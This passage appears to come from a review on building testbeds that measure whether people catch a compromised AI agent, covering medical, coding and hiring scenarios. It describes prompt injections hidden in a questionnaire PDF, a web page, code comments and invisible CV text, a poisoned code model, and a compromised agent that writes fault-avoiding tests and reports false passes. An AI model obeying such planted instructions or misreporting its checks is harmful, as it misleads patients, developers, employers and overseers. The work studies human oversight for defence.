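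| Choose transport | Tool description | A rival's fare looks $10 too high | None without an independent fare | Low with a fare page, otherwise close to impossible |

All five perception scenarios leave evidence that the participant could in principle read or look up, but three of the other four may leave none. If people noticed fewer of the memory and action faults, the cause might be this lack of evidence rather than any special trust in an agent's memory or tools.

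The web-search scenario is easier to judge. A malicious page near the top of the search results makes the agent switch off its search tool and make up citations in its answer. Participants used a desktop or laptop computer, so they could presumably search for a cited article and find that it didn't exist. But language models sometimes invent citations without being attacked, so a participant who spots a false reference has noticed the harm but may reasonably think it is an ordinary error. The researchers have to decide in advance whether that counts as noticing the fault.

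### What a check is worth

Even when evidence exists, ignoring it can be reasonable. Checking pays off when:

*chance of a fault × loss that the check would prevent > cost of the check*

In the travel example, the loss is $7. If the assistant's time is worth $15 an hour, a 20-second look at a fare page costs about 8 cents, which is worthwhile if more than about 1.2% of recommendations are wrong. If working out the fare from a table of distances and rates took two minutes, the check would cost 50 cents and the threshold would rise to about 7%. With faults in 2% of jobs, a sensible assistant would make the quick check and skip the slow one. A testbed that offered only the slow check might record that assistant as careless for skipping it.

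People do not always make a check, even when it takes little effort. In one type of *SusBench* manipulation, an extra fee stayed hidden until the shopper clicked on a line of text, and participants avoided this type less than half the time.

Li and colleagues found that a warning that interrupted people raised the share who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% in the web-search scenario, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel scenario. They attribute the difference to the mental effort of verifying a travel plan. The same pattern would also appear if people interrupted in the travel scenario had looked for evidence of an attack and found none.

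A simple pilot could help separate these explanations. The researchers would tell a few people what kind of fault the scenario contains and ask them to find it using only what participants will have. If they fail, the scenario can't measure vigilance. If they succeed, the time they take gives a rough estimate of the effort checking requires, probably a low one because they know what they are looking for.

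A second pilot should use versions of the tasks without the attack. When Cuvin and colleagues removed the manipulations from their artificial websites, people completed every task and none ended up with the unwanted result. This makes it much easier to attribute the failures in the main test to the manipulations rather than to confusing websites.

### A study of manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent. The researchers built a separate website for each of 16 manipulative designs, modelled on services such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube. One site slipped an extra item into the basket of a shopper buying paper towels. Another had already ticked a box agreeing to personalised advertising. Participants used a fictional John Doe's details, including his address and password, so they never exposed their own data.

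The 22 participants, aged 20 to 59, worked over Zoom for about an hour at $25 an hour. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and the two conditions. In the overseeing condition, participants watched recordings of work done by OpenAI's Operator, the most cautious of the six agents the researchers had tested.

Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing an agent. The paper reports that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but its published rates show improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, so many of the differences amount to one or two participants. People also noticed less while overseeing. When asked whether they had seen any deceptive design, they answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone.

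Operator's behaviour probably explains much of this odd combination. When the researchers tested it without a human overseer, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings resembled those runs, a participant could succeed in most tasks by letting the video play. In the 11 tasks that Operator had handled safely, participants avoided the manipulation 90% of the time on average when working alone and 98% when overseeing Operator. In the five where it had stopped to ask, the average rose from 33% to 54%. The researchers also recorded 17 successes in which the overseeing participant had not noticed the manipulation. A compromised agent would not make the safe choices for its user, and in most cases it would not ask the helpful questions either.

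The definition of a correct result is also a problem. On the sites with countdown timers or claims of scarce stock, participants were counted as avoiding the manipulation only if they bought a product without the timer or claim. Someone who ignored a timer and chose the product for its price would still have failed. When people worked alone, the researchers most often recorded personal preference, such as liking a brand, as the reason for success, so some of those people may have avoided the manipulation by taste alone.

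In three other tasks, participants could avoid the manipulation only by abandoning the task. One told them to subscribe to a content creator, but subscribing meant agreeing to share personal information. These three tasks had the lowest rates of avoidance under oversight, between 25% and 50%. Participants could skip a task, but they had little reason to refuse an explicit instruction in order to protect a fictional man. Cuvin and colleagues adopted a rule that people must be able to both finish the task and avoid the manipulation, which would have excluded all three.

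The questionnaire after every task also revealed the study's purpose, because it defined deceptive design and asked participants whether they had seen any. From the second task onwards, they had good reason to look for tricks, which may have raised avoidance rates in both conditions.

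## Healthcare scenarios

In HAT-Lab's medical task, an agent helps the participant write a medical report from a patient's depression questionnaire. Li and colleagues hid instructions for the agent in the questionnaire's PDF. The instructions interfere with the scoring, so the agent reports a dangerously high risk for a patient who isn't severely depressed. A participant can catch this by comparing the report with the patient's answers.

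### A score of 6 reported as 21

The questionnaire is the PHQ-9, on which patients say how often each of nine symptoms of depression has bothered them in the past two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so the total can be anything from 0 to 27. Santa Clara County's *Patient Health Questionnaire 9 (PHQ 9)* (2024) pairs each range of scores with a proposed action:

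| Score | Severity | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | None or minimal | None |
| 5–9 | Mild | Wait, and repeat the questionnaire at follow-up |
| 10–14 | Moderate | Make a treatment plan and consider counselling, follow-up or medication |
| 15–19 | Moderately severe | Treat with medication, psychotherapy or both |
| 20–27 | Severe | Start medication immediately, with a fast referral to a specialist if impairment is severe or treatment works poorly |

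An invented patient has slept badly on more than half the days, which scores 2. On several days she has also felt low, lost interest in things, been tired and had trouble concentrating, and each of these adds 1. She answers "not at all" to the other four questions, so her total is 6. Her doctor would normally wait and repeat the questionnaire later. If a compromised agent reports 21 instead, the doctor should start medication at once under the same guidance.

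A participant who opened her questionnaire wouldn't need to add up the answers to see the fault. A total of 21 requires at least seven answers above zero, and she gave five. Any questionnaire that adds up to 6 has at least three zeros, which cap the total at 18. The fault is therefore quick to confirm for someone who knows how the scoring works and thinks to look.

A smaller change would be harder to catch. Raising a score from 9 to 10 moves a patient from mild to moderate, and someone would have to check the addition to notice. Ten is also a common cutoff in screening for a current major depressive episode. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* reports that this cutoff has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86% against semi-structured psychiatric interviews. Even correctly calculated scores therefore misclassify some patients, so a doctor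 could attribute a surprising score to ordinary screening error rather than tampering.

The direction of the error also matters. Most doctors who saw a false 21 would presumably talk to the patient before prescribing anything, and might then discover the mistake. A false 6 for a severely depressed patient could do more harm, because the recommended response to a 6 is to wait. HAT-Lab tests only the inflated score, and its task ends with the report, so it can't show whether a later conversation would have corrected the mistake.

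### Whose behaviour the task measured

Participants rated the medical manipulation the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, yet they noticed only 7.3% of the faults in that task. Li and colleagues call this an "awareness-action gap" and conclude that people know when a task is risky but don't act any more safely. The order of the questions undermines this conclusion. Participants gave their ratings only after learning what the manipulation was, so they may have been alarmed to learn about the false depression score without having worried while writing the report.

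The 7.3% mostly describes how people without clinical training behave when they do a clinician's job. Only 24 of the 303 participants worked in healthcare, against 119 in IT and other technical jobs. Li and colleagues say they assigned the specialist tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, but they put the medical task in the same block as two programming tasks, so a relevant background could mean software experience. If the three blocks were about equal in size, roughly 100 people wrote the medical report, and at most a quarter of them worked in healthcare. The 7.3% would then be about seven people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 14%.

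Clinicians might do better or worse. A psychiatrist would know how serious a score of 21 is and might go straight to the ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. But a doctor who receives correctly totalled questionnaires every day may have stopped checking them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about experts, who were mainly technical people, may not extend to medicine. Evidence about clinicians has to come from experiments that gave them wrong AI advice. The experiments below had no attacker, but their designers had to solve many of the same problems.

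### Building trust before the first error

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard breast imaging scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

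When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The last group had only five radiologists, according to the publisher's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the ten correct cases were there to make the system credible. If the first suggestion had been obviously wrong, some radiologists would probably have ignored the system from then on, and the experiment would have measured how people treat a tool they already distrust. A real attack is more likely to compromise a tool that has worked well for months, so a security study needs to start with a similar run of correct suggestions.

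The opening also gave the radiologists a good reason to trust the system. A system that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was in the second set, has only about a 3% chance of getting ten cases right in a row. Radiologists who concluded that it was more accurate were reasoning sensibly from evidence the researchers had arranged. Part of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be reasonable trust in a track record that no longer applied. The design still works for a security study, because a compromised agent also benefits from the reputation it earned before the attack.

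The size of the drop, from 79.7% to 19.8%, is less informative. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and there is no way to separate them without unaided readings.

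The experiment also did not test whether the trust-building worked, because every radiologist went through it. Average reading times fell over the session. This is consistent with a worry reported by Health Imaging, that radiologists who trust an AI stop engaging critically with its results, but practice would also speed them up. A better test would place an obvious error among the first ten cases for a random half of the radiologists and compare how the two halves handled the later errors.

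HAT-Lab has no such run of correct work. Its participants met a fault in their first task, although most didn't notice it and may have come away thinking the agent was reliable. It would be easy to extend the medical task by having participants process ten correctly scored questionnaires, at perhaps a minute each, before the tampered one. Those ten would also serve as clean trials.

### How much of the error the AI caused

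Doctors also make mistakes without AI, so a doctor whose wrong answer matches the AI's may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a randomised study, handles this problem best. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid health service each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The cases came from a pool of 40 that the researchers had selected for difficulty. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see a copilot that listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

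The copilot helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with it and 65% of those without it. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

The researchers also ran the copilot in the background of the 120 unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctor, to see how often doctors would make the copilot's mistakes anyway. When the visible copilot was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the hidden copilot was wrong, the first diagnosis still matched its mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), which suggests that doctors would have made many of the 29 mistakes without seeing the copilot. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37), so the copilot may have misled doctors often or not at all.

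A testbed could use this method. In HAT-Lab's medical task, for example, a comparison group would score the same questionnaire without an agent. Few people adding nine small numbers would get 21 by accident, so the agent would have caused nearly every false 21 in the group that used it. The comparison matters much more in HAT-Lab's coding and hiring tasks, where people working alone often disagree.

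Another approach is to record the doctor's own answer before showing the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Across all 736 answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

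The change comes moments after the advice, so there is little doubt that the advice prompted it. The drawback, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of privacy, is that the physicians weren't really delegating.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right the first time ended up wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong ended up right after seeing a correct one.

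The gap made it harder for experts to remember their first answers, but it also introduced uncertainty, because experts who judge the same image twice don't always give the same number. Some would have crossed the 25% line without any AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 38 reversals were ordinary variation.

The 7% is also easy to misread because its denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right. In Chanda and colleagues' data, 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%) were cases in which physicians gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong. But physicians started out right and CORA was wrong in only 48 decisions, so they gave up a correct answer in 35% of those. The 35% figure is more useful for security because it describes what physicians do when the AI is wrong.

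Even a well-measured effect may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. If that holds more widely, some of what researchers attribute to trust in machines is how people take advice from any source when they are unsure.

### What a clinician can check

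Medical simulations range from a page of text to a conversation with a patient, and the main practical difference between them is what the clinician can do when in doubt.

The cheapest healthcare scenario is a written case. Everyone gets the same facts, and a clinician who has doubts can reread them but can't obtain more. Researchers can plant errors precisely. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases, and a randomly chosen group received AI suggestions that contained serious errors in three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Explaining the advice may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study of written cases in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

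Chanda and colleagues also gave physicians cited sources to check, and their most worrying result concerns how physicians used them. In 48 decisions, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians who found no source supporting CORA kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who judged that at least one source supported it abandoned their correct answer in 15 of 23. Checking the evidence, which is good practice, made these physicians' decisions worse.

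The researchers didn't assign this support at random, so a physician already drawn to the wrong answer may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the answer and its sources separately. A testbed could test this by presenting the same wrong advice with a source that seems to support it, an irrelevant source or no source. An attacker who can tamper with a hospital's guidelines could supply both the bad advice and the document that appears to justify it.

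With a set of images, clinicians can examine the original evidence and form their own view. Rosbach and colleagues let the experts zoom in and showed them which cells the AI had detected. Their AI was a working detector that made real errors. About half its results were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial mistakes. Using real errors keeps researchers from inventing implausible ones, but they can't choose where the errors occur.

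They also limited the time for checking by showing half the images with a ten-second countdown. The countdown didn't change how often experts dropped a correct answer for a wrong one, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates with it and 19 of 280 without it. These errors were larger under time pressure, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points rather than 19.4, but with 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that experts moved further towards the AI's estimates with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues concede that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown only partly imitates.

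An AI's answer can cause harm even when an expert only partly accepts it. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the expert's final estimate depended on their first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and on the AI's estimate, with a weight of 0.44. Setting aside the model's constant term, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 29%. Even this partial shift crosses the 25% line and could change which test the patient gets.

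Researchers can also use an image set to test what happens when an AI leaves something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of the cancers in a set of difficult cases when working alone, but only 39% when they had an AI that missed the cancers. HAT-Lab's medical task has no comparable test, but it could add one with an agent that summarises the questionnaire accurately but omits the answer about self-harm.

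A simulated record system would add the patient's history. If last month's score was 5 and the notes don't mention depression, a sudden 21 looks odd even to a doctor who never opens the questionnaire. None of the four main studies here used such a system. The history is difficult to write because it has to be consistent throughout, or participants could report an accidental contradiction instead of the planted fault.

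In an acted consultation, the doctor can gather new evidence. In Cusacovich and colleagues' study, doctors could question and physically examine the patient and use simple clinic tests, but the simulator refused requests for scans and laboratory work. The doctors were also told not to consult outside sources, a check they would have in practice. The researchers audited the transcripts and found that the simulated patient had departed from its instructions in 16 of the 260 consultations, but excluding these barely changed the main result. Such an audit would be essential in a study of a compromised agent, because a patient who volunteers too much could reveal the fault.

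The table applies each setting to the invented patient whose score of 6 became 21:

| Setting | Study | What a clinician can check | What could expose the false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written case | Chanda and colleagues | The case and any cited sources | The nine answers, if the case includes them |
| Image set | Dratsch and colleagues; Rosbach and colleagues | The original images | A scan of the completed questionnaire |
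| Record system | None of the four | Earlier results, prescriptions and notes | A much lower score last month |
| Acted consultation | Cusacovich and colleagues | What the patient says and what an examination finds | Asking about the patient's mood and sleep |

HAT-Lab's medical task is near the top of this table because its main evidence is a single document. This is enough to test whether people compare an agent's report with its source, and a more elaborate setting would mostly add noise. To learn whether a false score would lead to a wrong prescription, researchers would need practising clinicians and a patient for them to talk to. Only a trial in real clinics could show how often this happens.

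## Software development scenarios

Programming suits a testbed because researchers can run the code a participant submits to check whether a planted fault remains, without relying on the participant's account. Li and colleagues made little use of this in HAT-Lab's two code tasks, which end with an agent's advice and a questionnaire. Other researchers have examined the submitted code in experiments with poisoned coding tools and with ordinary bugs.

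### A lookalike package and a skewed code review

In one HAT-Lab task, the participant wants to add a function to a program and asks the agent which software library to use. The agent finds a false developer guide that Li and colleagues planted in its knowledge base and recommends the package named in it. The package is malicious, and its name resembles that of a well-known AI company.

Participants get the complete code of gptme, a real open-source AI assistant, and can look through it as they would at work. A participant could expose the fault by comparing the package name the agent gave with the one in the library's official documentation. Reading the name carefully would not be enough, because it contains no misspelling. The participant could also check the package's page on a public index, where a recent upload by an unknown publisher would be a warning sign. If the researchers have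 not registered the name, there will be no page, and the participant may conclude that the agent invented the package, which language models sometimes do without being attacked.

In the other task, the participant assesses code submitted by a job candidate. Comments in code normally explain it to other programmers, but some in this submission are instructions to the agent that distort its verdict on the code's quality and security. Reviewing the code independently takes skill and time. It is easier to open the file and look for comments that make no sense as explanations. A participant could therefore catch the attack without being able to judge the code, or reject the agent's verdict without seeing the comments. The log should show whether the participant opened the file, so that researchers can tell these cases apart.

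A participant who finds text addressed to an AI may still not recognise it as an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured hidden text addressed to AI on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that projects mostly used it to direct their own agents. A developer who is used to such text might dismiss a hostile comment as routine, although such an instruction should look more suspicious in a job application. Researchers could test whether participants can tell hostile instructions from harmless ones by adding a harmless one, such as a request to follow the project's formatting rules, to some of the trials that contain no attack.

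Li and colleagues recommended both tasks for people with a technical job or more than three years of coding experience. They reported that IT professionals noticed the faults less often than general users did. These results come from the questionnaire and don't show whether anyone would have installed the package or accepted the candidate's code.

### Poisoned suggestions for professional developers

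In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues graded the code that developers produced with a corrupted assistant. They imitated a poisoning attack, which plants bad examples in the public code that language models learn from. They trained an open model on insecure code until it suggested similar code whenever a request contained certain ordinary programming terms. They then connected it to a working extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor.

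Thirty professional developers from three companies took part. They had ten years of programming experience on average and were divided into three groups of ten. One group had a tool that wrote code from a description in English. Another had a tool that suggested how to complete a line as the developer typed. The third had no AI tool. Each group included four people who worked in cybersecurity.

Each developer did three short tasks in random order: encrypting social security numbers, fetching student records from a database, and looking up the internet address for a domain name. The researchers told them to imagine they were building a real application but did not reveal that the tools were poisoned. The table shows how many developers in each group submitted code with each weakness, whether or not it came from the tool.

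| Weakness in the submitted code | Tool that writes code | Tool that completes lines | No AI tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Encryption key that never changes | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption method | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| Database query open to manipulation | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command open to manipulation | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The database task shows why the group without a tool is needed. Nine of the ten developers with the code-writing tool submitted a vulnerable query, all using the poisoned suggestion, but nine of the ten developers without AI made the same kind of mistake. The result is therefore not evidence that the attack made vulnerable queries more common. The effect on the encryption method is much clearer, at 80% with the tool against 11% without, and is unlikely to be chance even in groups this small. The difference for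 system commands, 70% against 20%, is less certain.

The developers without a tool were not necessarily more vigilant. Four of them used the same web page, whose example generated a random key. In the address task, eight wrote safe code because they left a setting at its default. Researchers who score only the finished code will therefore conclude that some people noticed a danger when they had only copied from a good source or kept a default.

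The two tools are also hard to compare. Developers with the line-completing tool accepted poisoned suggestions in 30% to 40% of cases, depending on the weakness, compared with 70% to 90% for those with the code-writing tool. But half of the first group pasted whole snippets from the web, and the tool made no suggestions for pasted code. The lower rate therefore reflects how often developers saw a poisoned suggestion as well as how often they rejected one. To separate the two, researchers would have to count only the suggestions that appeared on the screen.

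People's stated trust in these tools was a poor guide to how they behaved. Before the experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly students. About half said they often or always trusted tools that complete lines, but only 12% said the same of tools that write code from a description. In the laboratory, developers accepted far more bad code from the second kind. The survey and the experiment used different samples, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be careful with questionnaires about trust.

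Security specialists did no better than the others. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a safe encryption key, compared with two of the 12 other developers with a tool. In interviews, most of the specialists knew about the dangers, and some had sensed that the tasks were about security, but they said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. One tried to generate a random key, ran into errors and went back to the key the tool had suggested. That developer apparently recognised the weakness but submitted it anyway, so a study should record separately whether participants notice a flaw and whether they fix it.

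All but one of the submitted programs worked, so nearly every insecure one would have passed ordinary tests. Manual review can also miss flaws. Oh and colleagues reviewed the code by hand and present one developer's address lookup as an example of secure work. It rejects input containing either of two special characters, but an attacker could use other characters to add a command in the kind of command shell the task used. Attacking each program would be a safer way to grade it.

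Time pressure probably explains only some of these results. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, unlimited time to solve coding problems with a compromised version of ChatGPT. There were two groups, each using a version compromised in a different way, and 7 of 8 people in one and 10 of 13 in the other submitted code with both planted vulnerabilities. Only two people reported anything odd. One of them submitted clean code, but thought the strange text was left over from a previous participant's clipboard. No group used an untampered tool, so the study can't show how many of the vulnerabilities people would have introduced anyway.

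### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues studied faults that no attacker had caused. Unlike these two experiments, theirs included tasks in which the AI got everything right. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. They then chose programming for the main experiment, partly because they could test objectively whether code was correct.

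The 36 participants each did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The program with the silent defect passed the supplied checks. The checks rejected the one with the visible failure and gave a comment explaining the problem. Participants had to use the agent and could not move on until the program passed the checks. They could edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and the sets of tasks, and showed participants their results after the first round.

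Dissanayake and colleagues separated three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how participants rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the result and how thoroughly they checked it. Behavioural oversight covers the checks that researchers can observe, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the code or running it on a new example. Effective oversight is whether the participant fixed the defect.

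Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they resolved a defect. They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects and were usually sure of their code when they missed the other 43. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones. Ratings of thoroughness differed more, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and finding a bug probably makes people feel thorough.

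### A refund that disappears

One of the six tasks was to add up the charges for each member of a gym or similar club. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges have no effect. In the version with the silent defect, the agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. Three invented tests show how easily a participant could miss this:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
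|---|---:|---:|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $25 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

The second test is sensible and relates directly to the requirements, but only the third exposes the defect. To find the defect by testing, a participant has to think of trying a refund and notice that the total should be zero. She could also find it by reading the code. Either way, she then has to correct the code. Nine of the 12 people who encountered this defect resolved it, the best result for any task.

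Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs and the participants' messages to trace how far each person got. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check. In 23 cases they took a generic step, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they looked into a particular risk, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of these cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more by reading and editing the code.

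In nine of the 43 failures, the evidence was on the screen, but participants misread it five times and failed to repair the code four times. In the other 34, they never produced the evidence. A questionnaire limited to whether participants had noticed anything would record most of them in the same way, although they would need different kinds of help. Someone who never tests refunds might benefit from a list of untested requirements, while someone who misreads a result might need the expected total beside it. The exact counts depend partly on judgement, as two researchers agreed on 75% of their classifications in a sample of the data.

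### Time, skill and warnings

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Part of this difference is the time taken to repair defects once they were found, so it doesn't show that slower checking works better. Participants also spent longer on the task with the lowest success rate (8.7 minutes on average) than on the one with the highest (6.1 minutes), so more time alone doesn't seem to be enough.

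The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart and breathing measures with a watch, but neither reliably distinguished successes from failures. The share of time spent not typing did distinguish them, at 62% for resolved defects and 43% for missed ones. People may have been reading and thinking during these pauses, but they may also have been waiting for the agent to rewrite the code. A future testbed could probably drop the glasses and spend the money on more participants.

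Programming skill helped participants resolve the silent defects. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The poor results of the security specialists in the study by Oh and colleagues don't contradict the benefit of programming skill, because their task was different. A missing refund breaks a rule that participants had in front of them, and a competent programmer can test for it. Nobody had asked the specialists to make the code secure, so they had to remember to consider security while trying to finish.

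Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did extra checks equally often in both rounds, but their second-round checks were better targeted. Seeing their results may have taught them what to look for. It also alerted at least one participant that the questions might contain a trap. The first round therefore gives a better estimate of how unsuspecting users behave.

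The evidence that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly is weaker. Participants succeeded in 12 of 24 tasks immediately after a visible failure and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That makes 13 successes in 35 tasks, but the study's overall rate of 40% after a visible failure would be 14, so one success is unaccounted for. The comparison rate of 39% before a visible failure is also misleading, because half of those tasks were in the second round, after participants had already met a visible failure and seen their results in the first. A cleaner test would give each person one silent defect and randomise whether a visible failure came earlier and how many correct tasks separated the two.

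### Building a better code task

Correct tasks are worth the extra time because a person who rejects everything would otherwise look vigilant. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. They recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions as incorrect and 74% of the correct ones as correct. Because they also rejected about a quarter of the correct assertions, they were much worse at telling the two apart than the 49% alone would suggest.

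Researchers also need to distinguish passing a test from being correct. Dissanayake and colleagues included visible checks in the situation they wanted to study because developers often stop looking for faults once a test passes. One participant reported assuming that the solution was correct once the checks passed. This was a fair test of judgement because the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Relying on the checks would have been sensible if participants had reason to believe they were complete. Researchers need their own hidden tests to grade the result, including attacks if the fault is a security weakness.

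The most important lesson may be that a study's findings depend on how difficult its tasks are. Success on silent defects ranged from 75% on the refund task to 8% (one of 12 people) on a task about class timetables. In the timetable task, the faulty code merged two classes if one began at the exact moment the other ended, because a single comparison used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A study that used only one of these tasks would have concluded that people catch either most silent defects or almost none, depending on the task.

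Participants' average confidence was similar on the two tasks, at 4.50 and 4.08, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem, and neither did the pilot. With 12 people per task, even the main study gives only rough rates, but they vary enough to show that a single scenario can't represent a whole class of faults. HAT-Lab has one lookalike package and one skewed code review. Testing several versions of each, from obvious to well hidden, would be more informative than measuring a precise rate for one.

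### Accidental defects and attacks

Dissanayake and colleagues designed the silent defects in their study to pass the checks, as an attacker would. But each defect broke a requirement in the task description, so a participant could find it by carefully testing every requirement. An attacker can introduce a fault that breaks none of them. For example, if a program encrypts data with a fixed key but does everything its users asked for, testing it against their requests will not reveal the weakness.

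Ordinary use is also less likely to reveal an attack. Eventually a member will get a refund, see that the total is wrong and complain, but a hidden security weakness may have no effect until an attacker exploits it, and the harm may be done before anyone finds it.

Attackers can also refine a fault by trying it on people before using it, which doesn't happen with accidental bugs. Ryu and colleagues improved one version of their attack after testing it on 22 pilot participants. Researchers may therefore underestimate a determined attacker if they haven't first tried their testbed's faults on people.

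The biggest difference is that a compromised agent can undermine checks that rely on it. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants asked the agent to handle unusual cases or write tests. This can help when a fault is accidental, but a compromised agent could write tests that avoid the fault, report that everything passed, and explain the code in a misleading way. Kaufman and colleagues found that explanations of the assertions brought no overall benefit. Poor explanations could make programmers less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation. A security study should therefore distinguish checks that depend on the agent from checks that don't.

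The 39% success rate on silent defects is not a sound estimate for attacks. It would probably be too high for a weakness that breaks no stated requirement, but it could be too low for a lookalike package, which takes only a minute to check once someone suspects it. The pattern of failure is more likely to be the same. People who run a few generic checks and then feel confident will probably do so with deliberate faults too, because they don't know whether they are facing a deliberate fault or an accidental one.

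HAT-Lab's package task could be rebuilt so that participants add six small features to gptme, each of which needs a library. The agent would recommend the right package four times, an outdated but harmless one once and the lookalike once, in varying order. The researchers would supply all the packages through a closed index, with pages that show each package's publisher and upload date. They could then see who opened a package's page, which package each person installed and whether the feature worked. The outdated package would show whether people react differently to an ordinary mistake, and a group working without an agent would show how many choose the lookalike by themselves. Participants could not write all six features in a 40-minute session, so the researchers would have to supply most of the code and leave participants only to choose and install the libraries.

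## Hiring scenarios

Researchers can test submitted code by running it, but they have no comparable test for a hiring decision, because two employers can choose different people from the same CVs and both have good reasons. A testbed for hiring therefore has to separate choices that a compromised agent has distorted from choices that are only debatable. HAT-Lab has one task in which the participant hires someone and another in which the participant applies for jobs, and this problem arises only in the hiring task.

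### A flattering CV and an odd word

In the CV task, the participant selects the best candidate from a set of PDF files. One file contains an indirect prompt injection in an invisible layer that the agent reads. The injection makes the agent exaggerate that candidate's merits by reporting extensive experience in mathematics, a priority in the job description, and by praising the candidate on invented criteria such as a superior education. The participant can check the mathematics claim against the visible CV, but the education claim is harder to refute because "superior" is partly a matter of opinion.

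In the cover-letter task, the agent writes several letters for the participant to send to employers. One job advertisement's web page contains text in a white font that makes the agent spell "University" in German. Li and colleagues designed this spelling as a watermark for AI-generated text, which an employer could use to catch applicants who send AI-written letters without reading them.

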